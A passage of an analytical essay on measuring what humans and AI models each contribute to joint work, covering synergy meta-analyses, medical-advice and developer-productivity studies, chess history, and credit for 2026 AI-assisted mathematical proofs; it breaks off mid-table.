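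In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of AI agents that is generally intelligent even though no single agent in it is. In their example, an agent that has to write a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, then combines the results. They would recognise a network as a patchwork AGI if it regularly solved tasks that none of its agents could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

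Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably "trivializes" the idea of a patchwork AGI, since a person can supply whatever the AI agents lack. They would still count a network of people and agents as one, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people did only narrow specialist or physical jobs.

In most work with today's models, people direct the model. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* points out that coding systems do far more when skilled programmers use them, but that people still set the goals and decide which changes count as progress. A programmer directing a coding agent therefore doesn't meet the condition, however good the results are. Mollick's research paper came closer because the model chose the question, but he still set the overall task and judged the result.

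### Whether a model can become part of someone's mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the body. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers considered the notebook part of Otto's mind because it does the same job for him as memory does for Inga. For this to hold, he must always have the notebook with him, find things in it easily and trust what it says.

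Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that people have always thought with the help of tools and now need to learn when to rely on generative AI. On this view, what a person can do with a model may count as an ability of that person, whose mind the model extends.

A chatbot has trouble meeting the condition about trust. Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, while a chatbot produces new statements, some of them false. It would be careless to accept them all as automatically as Otto accepts his notes, but a user who checks them is treating the chatbot more like an adviser than a memory.

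Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected more generally that Clark and Chalmers assumed anything closely connected to a thinking system must be part of it. They jokingly gave the example of a pencil that thinks two plus two is four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replied that he never claimed the pencil thinks. He argued that no single neuron thinks either, but neurons together make up something that does.

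Clark's reply defends a claim about the pair, but it doesn't support any claim about the model alone. Even if a person and a model form one generally intelligent mind, the model itself may be no more generally intelligent than a neuron. Learning about the model from the pair's success requires knowing how well the person and the model each do alone.

### Two ways to score a team

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measure both augmentation and synergy in human-AI teams. Augmentation is how much the team outperforms the human alone. Synergy, as before, is how much it outperforms whichever of the two does better alone.

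Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, an AI answers 85, and the two together answer 78. Augmentation is +18, so the person is right to feel that the AI helped, but synergy is −7 because the AI would have done better alone.

Synergy is a safer measure of whether people get more out of a model than comparing the team with the AI alone, because it counts only gains beyond what the person or the AI could already do. If the person scores 80, the AI 40 and the team 80, the team beats the AI by 40 points even if the person ignored everything the AI suggested.

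Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. On this scale, people working with AI scored an average of 0.64 higher than people alone (augmentation), a medium to large improvement. They scored an average of 0.23 lower than the better of the people or the AI alone (synergy), a small but statistically significant loss. Most of the AI in these experiments was older than today's language models and did a single job, such as classifying images.

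Two of the tasks they discuss come from the same earlier study, which used the same procedure and an AI of the same accuracy for both:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. We can roughly estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's if we assume that they always picked one of the two, and that people and AI made their mistakes independently. When exactly one of the answers was right, people judging the hotel reviews would have picked it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent if they had always trusted the AI. With the birds, they would have picked it about 86 per cent of the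 time, compared with 61 per cent if they had always trusted themselves.

The same pattern held across the experiments. Synergy averaged +0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better.

The bird result also shows that an AI doesn't need much intelligence to produce synergy. An AI that can only name birds is about as narrow as a chess program, but it improved people's performance by nine points. Negative synergy doesn't count against a model, because if a model were better than people at everything, they would have little to add and their mistakes would make the combined result worse.

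In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, because there was no solo score to compare. Those are the tasks on which Evans and colleagues would expect groups to do best, so the negative average is little evidence of how groups perform on them.

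### The same comparison with generative AI

In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged +0.53 and synergy −0.35. Without the most unusual experiments, synergy was still negative, at −0.20.

The two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is notable. Comparing them doesn't show that synergy has got worse, because the margins of error overlap. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured the AI alone, so most tested whether AI helps people but not whether people help the AI. The update also covers only peer-reviewed work, so few of its experiments can have used the models of late 2026. The team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

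In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues saw more promise in creative tasks, where synergy averaged +0.19, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. In the update, synergy was instead higher in studies that divided the work between the person and the AI. This result came from testing many study features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divided the work may differ in other ways, so the finding needs an experiment designed to check it.

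### When the person gets in the way

An experiment with medical advice traced where information available from a model can be lost when a person works with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each descriptions of a medical problem to imagine having. The participants had to decide what kind of care they needed and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine. Bean and colleagues also gave the descriptions directly to the models, and had GPT-4o play the patient in a separate set of conversations.

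| Who named the condition | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% |
| Model during a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant after the conversation | under 34.5% |
| GPT-4o playing the patient, after the conversation | 60.7% |

Part of the loss came from what people told the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 participants began with incomplete information, and only seven of them later added to it. More was lost between the model's suggestions and the final answer. The models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 on average, of which 39 per cent were correct, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

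The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one model told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room.

The control group was more likely than the people who used a model to name a relevant condition, and about as good at choosing the right care. So on this task, the models didn't help people more than a search engine could.

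"Model alone" is a slightly misleading name for the condition that scored 94.9 per cent, because doctors and researchers wrote the description and asked the question, and they did it well. The comparison is between a careful way of using the model and the way most people used it. That supports the idea that better use gets more out of the same model, although here better use would mostly have meant passing on the whole description. The scoring may also have favoured the models, since one correct condition was enough and a longer list was more likely to include one.

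These models date from 2024, and the participants used them between August and October of that year. A newer model might ask better questions and give more definite answers. Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores alone would solve the problem, because scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did when using the same models.

### Programmers at work

Programmers know their subject better than these patients did, and they can run the code to check it. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR tested how AI affected programmers' work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could,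 they usually used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

*IACDM* (2026), a paper on software development methods, notes that developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. Users' belief that they got a lot out of a model is therefore poor evidence that they did.

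The slowdown is less certain than it first appears. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduced the figure from METR's data, but with a method better suited to such a small group, the margin of error just includes zero. The average also doesn't show how often AI helped. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so given the data, AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of the tasks.

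METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex, and reported on it in February 2026. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits were 4 per cent faster, but both margins of error include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore probably missed many tasks on which AI helps most. METR believes that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much.

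Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI for the research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company had told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code). The developers used Cursor and Claude Code while Anthropic's models advanced from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

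Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The company changed in other ways too, so He and colleagues compared each developer before and after starting to use AI, and with other developers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46 per cent increase. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers first used AI, and the rest of the increase came gradually as they used it more. The added pull requests were larger, and longer hours could explain few of them.

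That gradual increase fits the idea that people learn to draw more out of a model. But better models arrived during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, its effect appeared as large as those of the real releases. Productive developers may also simply use AI more. The company also paid for much more computation, with spending on Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Two stricter methods give increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

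The developers' role also changed. By the end, the company credited about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The company didn't have to reverse more changes than before, which suggests that quality didn't drop suddenly, although problems that take years to appear would not show up.

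Gains may be even larger at the companies that make the models. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated in July that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from the company's report that staff were merging eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

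None of these studies gave the AI the same work without a developer, so they all measure augmentation. Most also measure speed or quantity. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), developers were asked what AI had newly made possible, and many described doing the same work faster. One had finished a year-long project in two months. That is very useful, but a person could have done the same project alone in a year, so the speedup doesn't necessarily mean that the developer and AI together had an intelligence the developer lacked.

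### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI argues that most people leave much of a model's ability unused. Its *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what the best AI can do and how far people and economies use it. Its main evidence is that, on the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile draws on seven times as much "thinking capabilities" as the median user. OpenAI also reports that the difference per message is almost threefold. Together, the figures suggest that heavy users send more than twice as many messages and that each message requires more work from the model.

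These figures measure how much computation people use, not how much they get out of it. OpenAI equates seven times the thinking power with seven times the computing power. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the company treats a count of reasoning tokens as a measure of productivity. A mathematician may use seven times as many tokens as someone planning dinners because her problems are harder, even if both get everything they need.

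OpenAI also has a financial interest in the claim, since it sells access to its models. If users are the bottleneck, customers with disappointing results have a reason to buy more AI rather than doubt it. Fortune reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, promoted the idea after the 2026 meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. The Decoder discussed similar arguments alongside reports that OpenAI was considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month.

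The overhang may still exist. Bean and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for it than OpenAI's usage figures, because it compared what people got from a model with what the same model could do when given the whole problem. But people in that experiment could send unlimited messages and still did badly, so using the model more would not have been enough.

There is less evidence that some people are much better than others at getting results from the same model. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI saved developers 6 per cent of their time on average and 25 per cent for the one who benefited most. Even if none of that difference is luck, it is far less than sevenfold, though METR's trial probably missed some of the keenest users. A direct test would give people of varying experience the same model, tasks and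 number of tokens. It would also include people working without the model, since an expert with a model may do well mainly because she is an expert.

### What happened in chess

Chess players have already tried working with computers. In 1998, a year after he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov organised a match in which both players could consult a computer. An online tournament in 2005 let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at getting the computers to examine the right positions and at comparing their suggestions. Kasparov concluded that weak players could beat stronger ones if they had a better method of working with their computers.

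The advantage disappeared as chess programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. By the late 2010s, human partners added little or nothing. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over a move, nearly all games now end in draws, so a human contribution, if there is one, can rarely change the result.

The experiments on teams fit this history. People improved the result on tasks where they were better than the AI and made it worse on tasks where the AI was better, and each new model is better than people at more tasks. If this continues, much of what skilled users now do for models, such as breaking up problems and catching errors, will become unnecessary, as choosing between chess programs did. The change in ARC-AGI-3 scores within 2026 suggests how quickly that could happen on some tasks.

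In chess, unlike most work, everyone agrees what counts as winning, and a program can check whether it has won without a person's judgment. When Mollick wanted an enjoyable website, success depended on whether people would enjoy it. A better model might have predicted that the first version would bore him, leaving him less to correct. But he would still have decided what he wanted, and his opinion of the site would have mattered even if the model had surpassed him at everything else.

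## How much of a joint result came from the human

Averages over hundreds of experiments show how well people and models usually do together, but not what each contributed when one person and one model solve a problem. Several of the most famous mathematical results of 2026 came from such pairs. After the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* People can accept that description and still disagree about how well Claude would have done with another mathematician or alone.

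Hours worked and amount of text written are misleading measures of how much a person contributed. According to thezvi, Eli Tyre spent 70 hours of screen time over two months building software that would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours. By hours, he did at most 1 per cent of the work. But the 7,000 is Claude Fable's own estimate, and the count leaves out Tyre's decisions about what to build. Anthropic researchers later published a shortened version of the Riemann proof, and according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they said that Claude wrote all of its code and documentation while people gave direction and suggestions. Counting text would give those people no credit for the shortened proof, though even a one-sentence direction can decide whether a project succeeds.

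### Testing each human input

A better method is to list everything the person did, then rerun the work with one item at a time removed or replaced, to see how far each one narrowed the model's search.

| What the person did | What it may have given the model | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the problem | A sign that a solution exists and is within reach | Let the model choose from a list of similar open problems |
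| Gave a hint or an approach | Part of the solution | Leave it out, or use a non-expert's hint |
| Restarted the model | More attempts | Let a program restart it on a fixed schedule |
| Corrected a mistake | The place of the mistake, and perhaps the repair | Tell the model only that something is wrong |
| Checked the answer | A choice among candidates | Let a proof checker or another model choose |

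Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its runs with a hint and in one run out of 1,000 without it. The hint makes success 500 times more likely, which is equivalent to about nine bits of outside information. If the model instead succeeds 50 per cent of the time with the hint and 40 per cent without it, the hint hardly mattered, even if it looks clever in the transcript.

Removing one input at a time can still mislead, because inputs often work only in combination. In an invented example, a model never solves a problem alone. It succeeds in 10 runs out of 100 when an expert only suggests the approach, in 20 when she only corrects its mistakes, and in 90 when she does both. Removing her suggestion lowers the number of successes from 90 to 20, and removing her corrections lowers it from 90 to 10. These losses of 70 and 80 add up to 150, more than the 90 successes there were.

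The standard way to divide credit in game theory is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. If the expert can't solve the problem without the model, the model gets credit for 35 of the 90 successes, her approach for 25 and her corrections for 30, which gives her 55 in total. But if we count her as one participant instead of two, she and the model get 45 each. It is better to publish the success rates because, unlike these shares, they don't depend on how we list the participants.

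Replacing an input can be more informative than removing it. If a non-expert gives the same kind of help and the model still succeeds, the work needed a helper but not an expert. If an older model succeeds with the same help, the help probably accounts for much of the result. If the older model fails with that help and the newer one succeeds, the improvement in the model made the difference. Each comparison needs several runs, and the model mustn't have seen the solution, so once a proof is public, a fair repeat needs a model trained before publication and without internet access.

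For most famous results the evidence comes from comparisons that nobody planned, and they are rarely as clean as this.

### Knuth's cycles

In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth (2026) explains in *Claude's Cycles* that the problem came up while he was writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a network of m³ points joined by one-way arrows. The task is to divide the arrows among three closed routes, each visiting every point exactly once, by a rule that works for any m.

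Knuth posed the question and conjectured that the answer was yes. His colleague Stappers gave the problem to Claude, prompted it and restarted it, and Claude found a rule that works for every odd m. Claude learned from Knuth's conjecture that the search was worth making, but it can't have learned the rule from him, because he didn't have one. The restarts gave Claude more attempts, but a simple program could have restarted it too. Stappers's prompts are harder to judge, because telling a model to keep notes is general good practice, but telling it which pattern to look for would supply part of the mathematics.

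According to slides on the case from ictp.acad.ro (2026), 11,502 routes visit all 27 points when m is 3, and 996 of them, about one in twelve, extend to every odd m. Knuth showed that 760 solutions of the type Claude found work for all odd m. The model needed only one of them, and finding any one takes nearly ten bits less information than finding a particular one. Working out a small case and looking for a pattern in it was therefore a promising strategy, though the model still had to find a pattern that held for every odd m.

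Stappers then had Claude work on even values of m for about four more hours, but it made only partial progress, so his way of working with Claude was not enough by itself to solve a problem of this kind. It may still have been necessary for the odd case. Somebody could test this cheaply by giving Opus 4.6 only the problem statement many times, with one program to restart it and another to check the routes.

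### A warm-up problem about black holes

A physics result depended more clearly on a hint. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a researcher asked GPT-5 Pro to find the hidden symmetries of an equation for the space around a black hole. These symmetries help explain why certain black holes don't deform under a steady tidal pull. The model failed when asked directly. After the researcher gave it a simpler equation of the same kind, for flat space, to work on first, it quickly found the symmetries of the original.

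The person who chose the warm-up already knew the symmetries. But flat space is one of the first simplifications a physicist would try. If there were eight natural simplifications, choosing the right one took only three bits of information, far less than it takes to write down the symmetries. The paper argues convincingly that the answer had too much structure to be a lucky guess. It leaves open whether GPT-5 Pro carried the idea over from the flat case, found a change of coordinates that turns one equation into the other, or was prompted by the warm-up to recall something from its training text, which would be memory rather than skill.

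Two repeat runs would show whether the model needed the physicist's knowledge or only general advice. In one, the model is told only to invent and solve an easier version of the problem before attempting the real one. If that works, the physicist contributed general advice that any harness could supply. In the other, the model gets an equally long warm-up on an unrelated equation, to check whether more computation alone explains the improvement.

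The number of runs also matters. If GPT-5 Pro had a 50 per cent chance with or without the warm-up, one failure followed by one success would happen a quarter of the time. Eight successes in ten runs with the warm-up, against one in ten without it, would be much better evidence that the warm-up helped. If it made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would occur less than once in 300 experiments.

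### What others have verified about the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a formula that estimates it. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by only 38,262. The hypothesis implies that the error stays comparably small however far one counts.

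Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November in a four-page note on his website, with the proof itself in Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out a correct proof of a different statement. Several proof checkers then accepted every step.

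Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in the others. This helps address the concern that using one program to check another's work is circular. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who checked the shortened version, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found no problems in their own checks.

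People are still far from understanding the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page explanation with help from three AI systems, but it still lacks readable proofs of several steps. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its president told the BBC that the institute wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By early December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

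These checks don't show who contributed what, because Lean accepts a valid proof from anybody. Anthropic gave no account of its own at the time. The Associated Press got no reply from the company for *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the company took no part in the announcement. According to Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, The Washington Post found it unclear how much each party had contributed or how much computing power they had used.

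The remaining source is a note by Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. The note is also not a careful record. In it, Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, then three days later called this a joke and apologised for it.

### Who did what, by Alpöge's account

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler number system. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes M times at each of N points, N × M can't be larger than d. Stepanov's method builds a low-degree polynomial that vanishes many times at each of the points to be counted, which forces the number of points to be small. Checking how many times the polynomial vanishes requires derivatives, a tool from calculus that has no equivalent for whole numbers.

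Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge says he found a chain of mathematical transformations to use in the proof, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that these transformations, called theta lifts, turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and that Claude suggested using about √X of them, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to control. Alpöge expects this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A timeline that he says Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November.

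He credits the human with the approach and the model with a decisive step within it. Both ideas take only a few words to state, so they can't be ranked by counting bits, but researchers could rank them by experiment. They could give the model only Stepanov's proof and count the runs in which it produces the chain. They could also give number theorists the chain and see whether any of them thinks of making it so long.

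Choosing the Riemann Hypothesis gave Claude no clue to the proof, since every mathematician already knew the problem. The choice did take unusual confidence, because Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Alpöge probably supplied few corrections near the end. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his summary of them, which he took from a machine-written one, "might make zero sense". He could hardly have caught subtle mistakes in those parts. Lean could, so a program seems to have replaced the expert in making these corrections. The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. But Alpöge's admission, if accurate, is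 also some of the best evidence that the model did substantial mathematics by itself.

Human experts may be able to check the story later by tracing the ideas in the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they had already analyzed an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Tracing the ideas would show which were new, though only the conversation records can show who had them first.

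### Comparisons that bear on the Riemann proof

Claude had worked on the problem before with less guidance. In August Anthropic described a result that began with a request about the Riemann Hypothesis itself. An unreleased version of Claude found something new about the function in the hypothesis as a by-product, but didn't prove the hypothesis. It wrote up the finding as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, then did. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but said the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to one.

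A simple request produced a lesser result in August, and weeks of work with an expert produced the full proof in November. Alpöge's contribution may not explain the whole difference, because the November work also used an internal version of Claude, which may have been a better one, and perhaps far more computation. To isolate his contribution, Anthropic would have to give the November model the August request and let it use as much computation as the successful project did.

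The opposite comparison is a human working without the model. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI and used a completely different approach. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, found the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo calls it unfit for submission and others are still checking it. If it holds up, a person could have proved the theorem without AI, and Claude would have contributed more by speeding up the proof than by making it possible. That would not make Claude any less capable at mathematics, since nobody had managed a proof in the previous 150 years.

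Fermat's Last Theorem has had a human proof since the 1990s, so a project to formalise it helps to separate the discovery of a proof from the labour of writing it in Lean. Anthropic set a team of Claude provers to work on 7 August, and they finished the main statement on 17 August. The result had 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, most of it machine-written. Claude can therefore produce millions of lines of valid Lean when the mathematics is known. The length of the Riemann proof, 17 million lines, is evidence of that ability and not of new ideas. Outsiders who mapped the Riemann proof found that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of it, while the rest builds background theory.

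Shortening the proof was another separate task, which an outside developer may have partly repeated with a different model. ITHome reports that when Anthropic published its 76,000-line version, he said he was about 70 per cent of the way to his own short version, at 35,000 lines, using a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 subscription. His claim is unconfirmed, and he too had the original proof to work from, but it suggests that this step didn't depend on Anthropic's staff or on Claude.

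Alpöge's record with other problems suggests that he is unusually good at choosing problems and steering models. In July he said that he had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials, with Claude's help. In August he announced an answer to an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages that he wrote using Claude and that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written", according to Quanta Magazine. However, he also works at a company whose best models few others can use, which may explain some of his success. If a dozen other number theorists had the same model and budget for six months, their results would show how much of his success came from his own skill.

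### Help that arrives before the run begins

An AI run can depend on people even when nobody guides it. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on its September result about the Navier–Stokes equations, and a person could hardly have guided each step of that many agents. But ETV Bharat reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company took up the problem when it heard that rival researchers were close to a solution.

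The rivals were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, summarises Buckmaster's account. The two had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, before a breakthrough on 15 August. When they contacted OpenAI, they learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. Buckmaster says OpenAI reached its answer using their approach. Others accuse the company of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, and OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing.

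Even in the innocent version of events, the laboratory received a valuable hint. If it has 1,000 famous problems to choose from, a rumour that a particular one is about to be solved provides about ten bits of information and justifies spending millions on that problem. A rumour about the method would be much more valuable. Counting the messages that people sent during the run would miss both kinds of hint. A fair repeat would use a model from before the two mathematicians began sharing their work with AI tools, and a prompt that only names the problem. OpenAI could also publish its agents' instructions to show whether they contained an approach.

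### Results with less human help

Some results seem to have needed much less from people. Lean's timeline lists nine Paul Erdős problems that a Google DeepMind system had solved autonomously by May 2026. In August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each came with a proof in Lean, and OpenAI put the computing cost at about $2,000 for all ten. At about $200 a problem, an expert's time would soon have cost more than the computing.

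OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts in October, which Understanding AI counts as 706 significant results. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the others could contain errors. No single mathematician could have coached a model through hundreds of problems the way Alpöge worked on one. The release is therefore stronger evidence than the Riemann proof that a model can do new mathematics without close guidance, though none of its results is as famous.

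However, a list of successes doesn't give a success rate. Seven hundred solutions from 1,000 attempted problems would mean that the model can usually solve a research problem. The same number from 100,000 would mean that it succeeds less than once in 100 tries, and that much of the achievement lies in sorting the correct solutions from the failures. If mathematicians did part of that sorting, they deserve some of the credit. Running the model on a fixed list of problems, with a fixed budget for each, and reporting every failure would give the success rate.

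As noze points out, a person also has to read a Lean proof's formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. For the Riemann Hypothesis, experts had settled this in advance, because the statement was already in Mathlib. For an obscure problem, the model may have written the statement, and a small mistake in it can turn a hard question into an easy one.

Deciding which questions are worth asking is harder to hand over, and harder to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgement about AI safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that once the testers remove a shortcut, newer models score lower than older ones, and OpenAI's models score below chance. He suggests that the benchmark's answers may reflect just one view of what research is good. The below-chance scores fit that reading, because a model with no taste would score at chance, and scoring lower takes a consistent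 preference for different research. The benchmark can't show whether those models or the people who wrote its answers have better taste.

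## Dividing the credit for progress, and what it means for forecasts

Changing one input at a time can divide the credit for AI progress as a whole, as well as for a single proof. An experimenter would test an old model and a new one, each with the methods used when the old model came out and again with today's best methods. If the old model already had general ability that the older methods didn't bring out, today's methods should bring its performance close to the new model's, but if the new model's training created the ability, most of the gap should remain.

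Suppose the four combinations solve the following numbers of problems out of 100. The scores are invented.

| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 25 |
| New model | 40 | 80 |

The total gain is 70 points, from 10 to 80. If the new model arrives first, it adds 30 points and the methods then add 40. If the methods arrive first, they add 15 and the model then adds 55. The Shapley value averages over both orders, giving the model 42.5 points of credit and the methods 27.5.

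The new methods add 15 points to the old model's score but 40 to the new one's. A method can work better on a stronger model. For example, software that prompts a model to check its answers helps only if the model can recognise its mistakes. The extra 25 points require both the new model and the new methods, so the Shapley value splits them equally between the two. The new methods also triple the old model's odds of solving a problem and multiply the new model's odds by six, so the extra gain isn't just a side effect of counting in percentages.

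Both sides of the dispute could find support in this table. Someone who works only with the new model sees its score double without further training, and correctly concludes that it had latent ability. But even with the best methods available, the old model scores only 25, less than the new model scores with the old methods. In practice, therefore, the old model could not do most of what the new one can.

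### Running the experiment fairly

The problems must be new enough that their answers aren't in either model's training data. Each model also needs its own tuning on a separate set of practice problems, since a prompt that works well for one may work badly for the other. All four combinations need the same amount of computation, or gains from extra computation will be attributed to the method.

Even then, the model's 42.5 points include the effects of new data and training methods as well as scale. To measure the effect of scale alone, the experimenter would need models trained in the same way with different amounts of computation.

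Testing each combination both with and without a human partner gives eight combinations, and people working without a model provide the baseline. In another invented example, a person alone solves 35 problems. Using the new methods, the pair solves 50 with the old model and 82 with the new one. Synergy is then 15 points with the old model and two with the new one. If researchers had set the pass mark for general intelligence at 50, the pair would have passed one model generation before the model did alone.

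### Experiments that come close

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment. The closest is a study of image generators by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They gave 1,893 people a picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it to a model. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3. They then ran each group's prompts on both models and used a program to score how closely the images matched the target. The table gives the improvement over DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts.

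| | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
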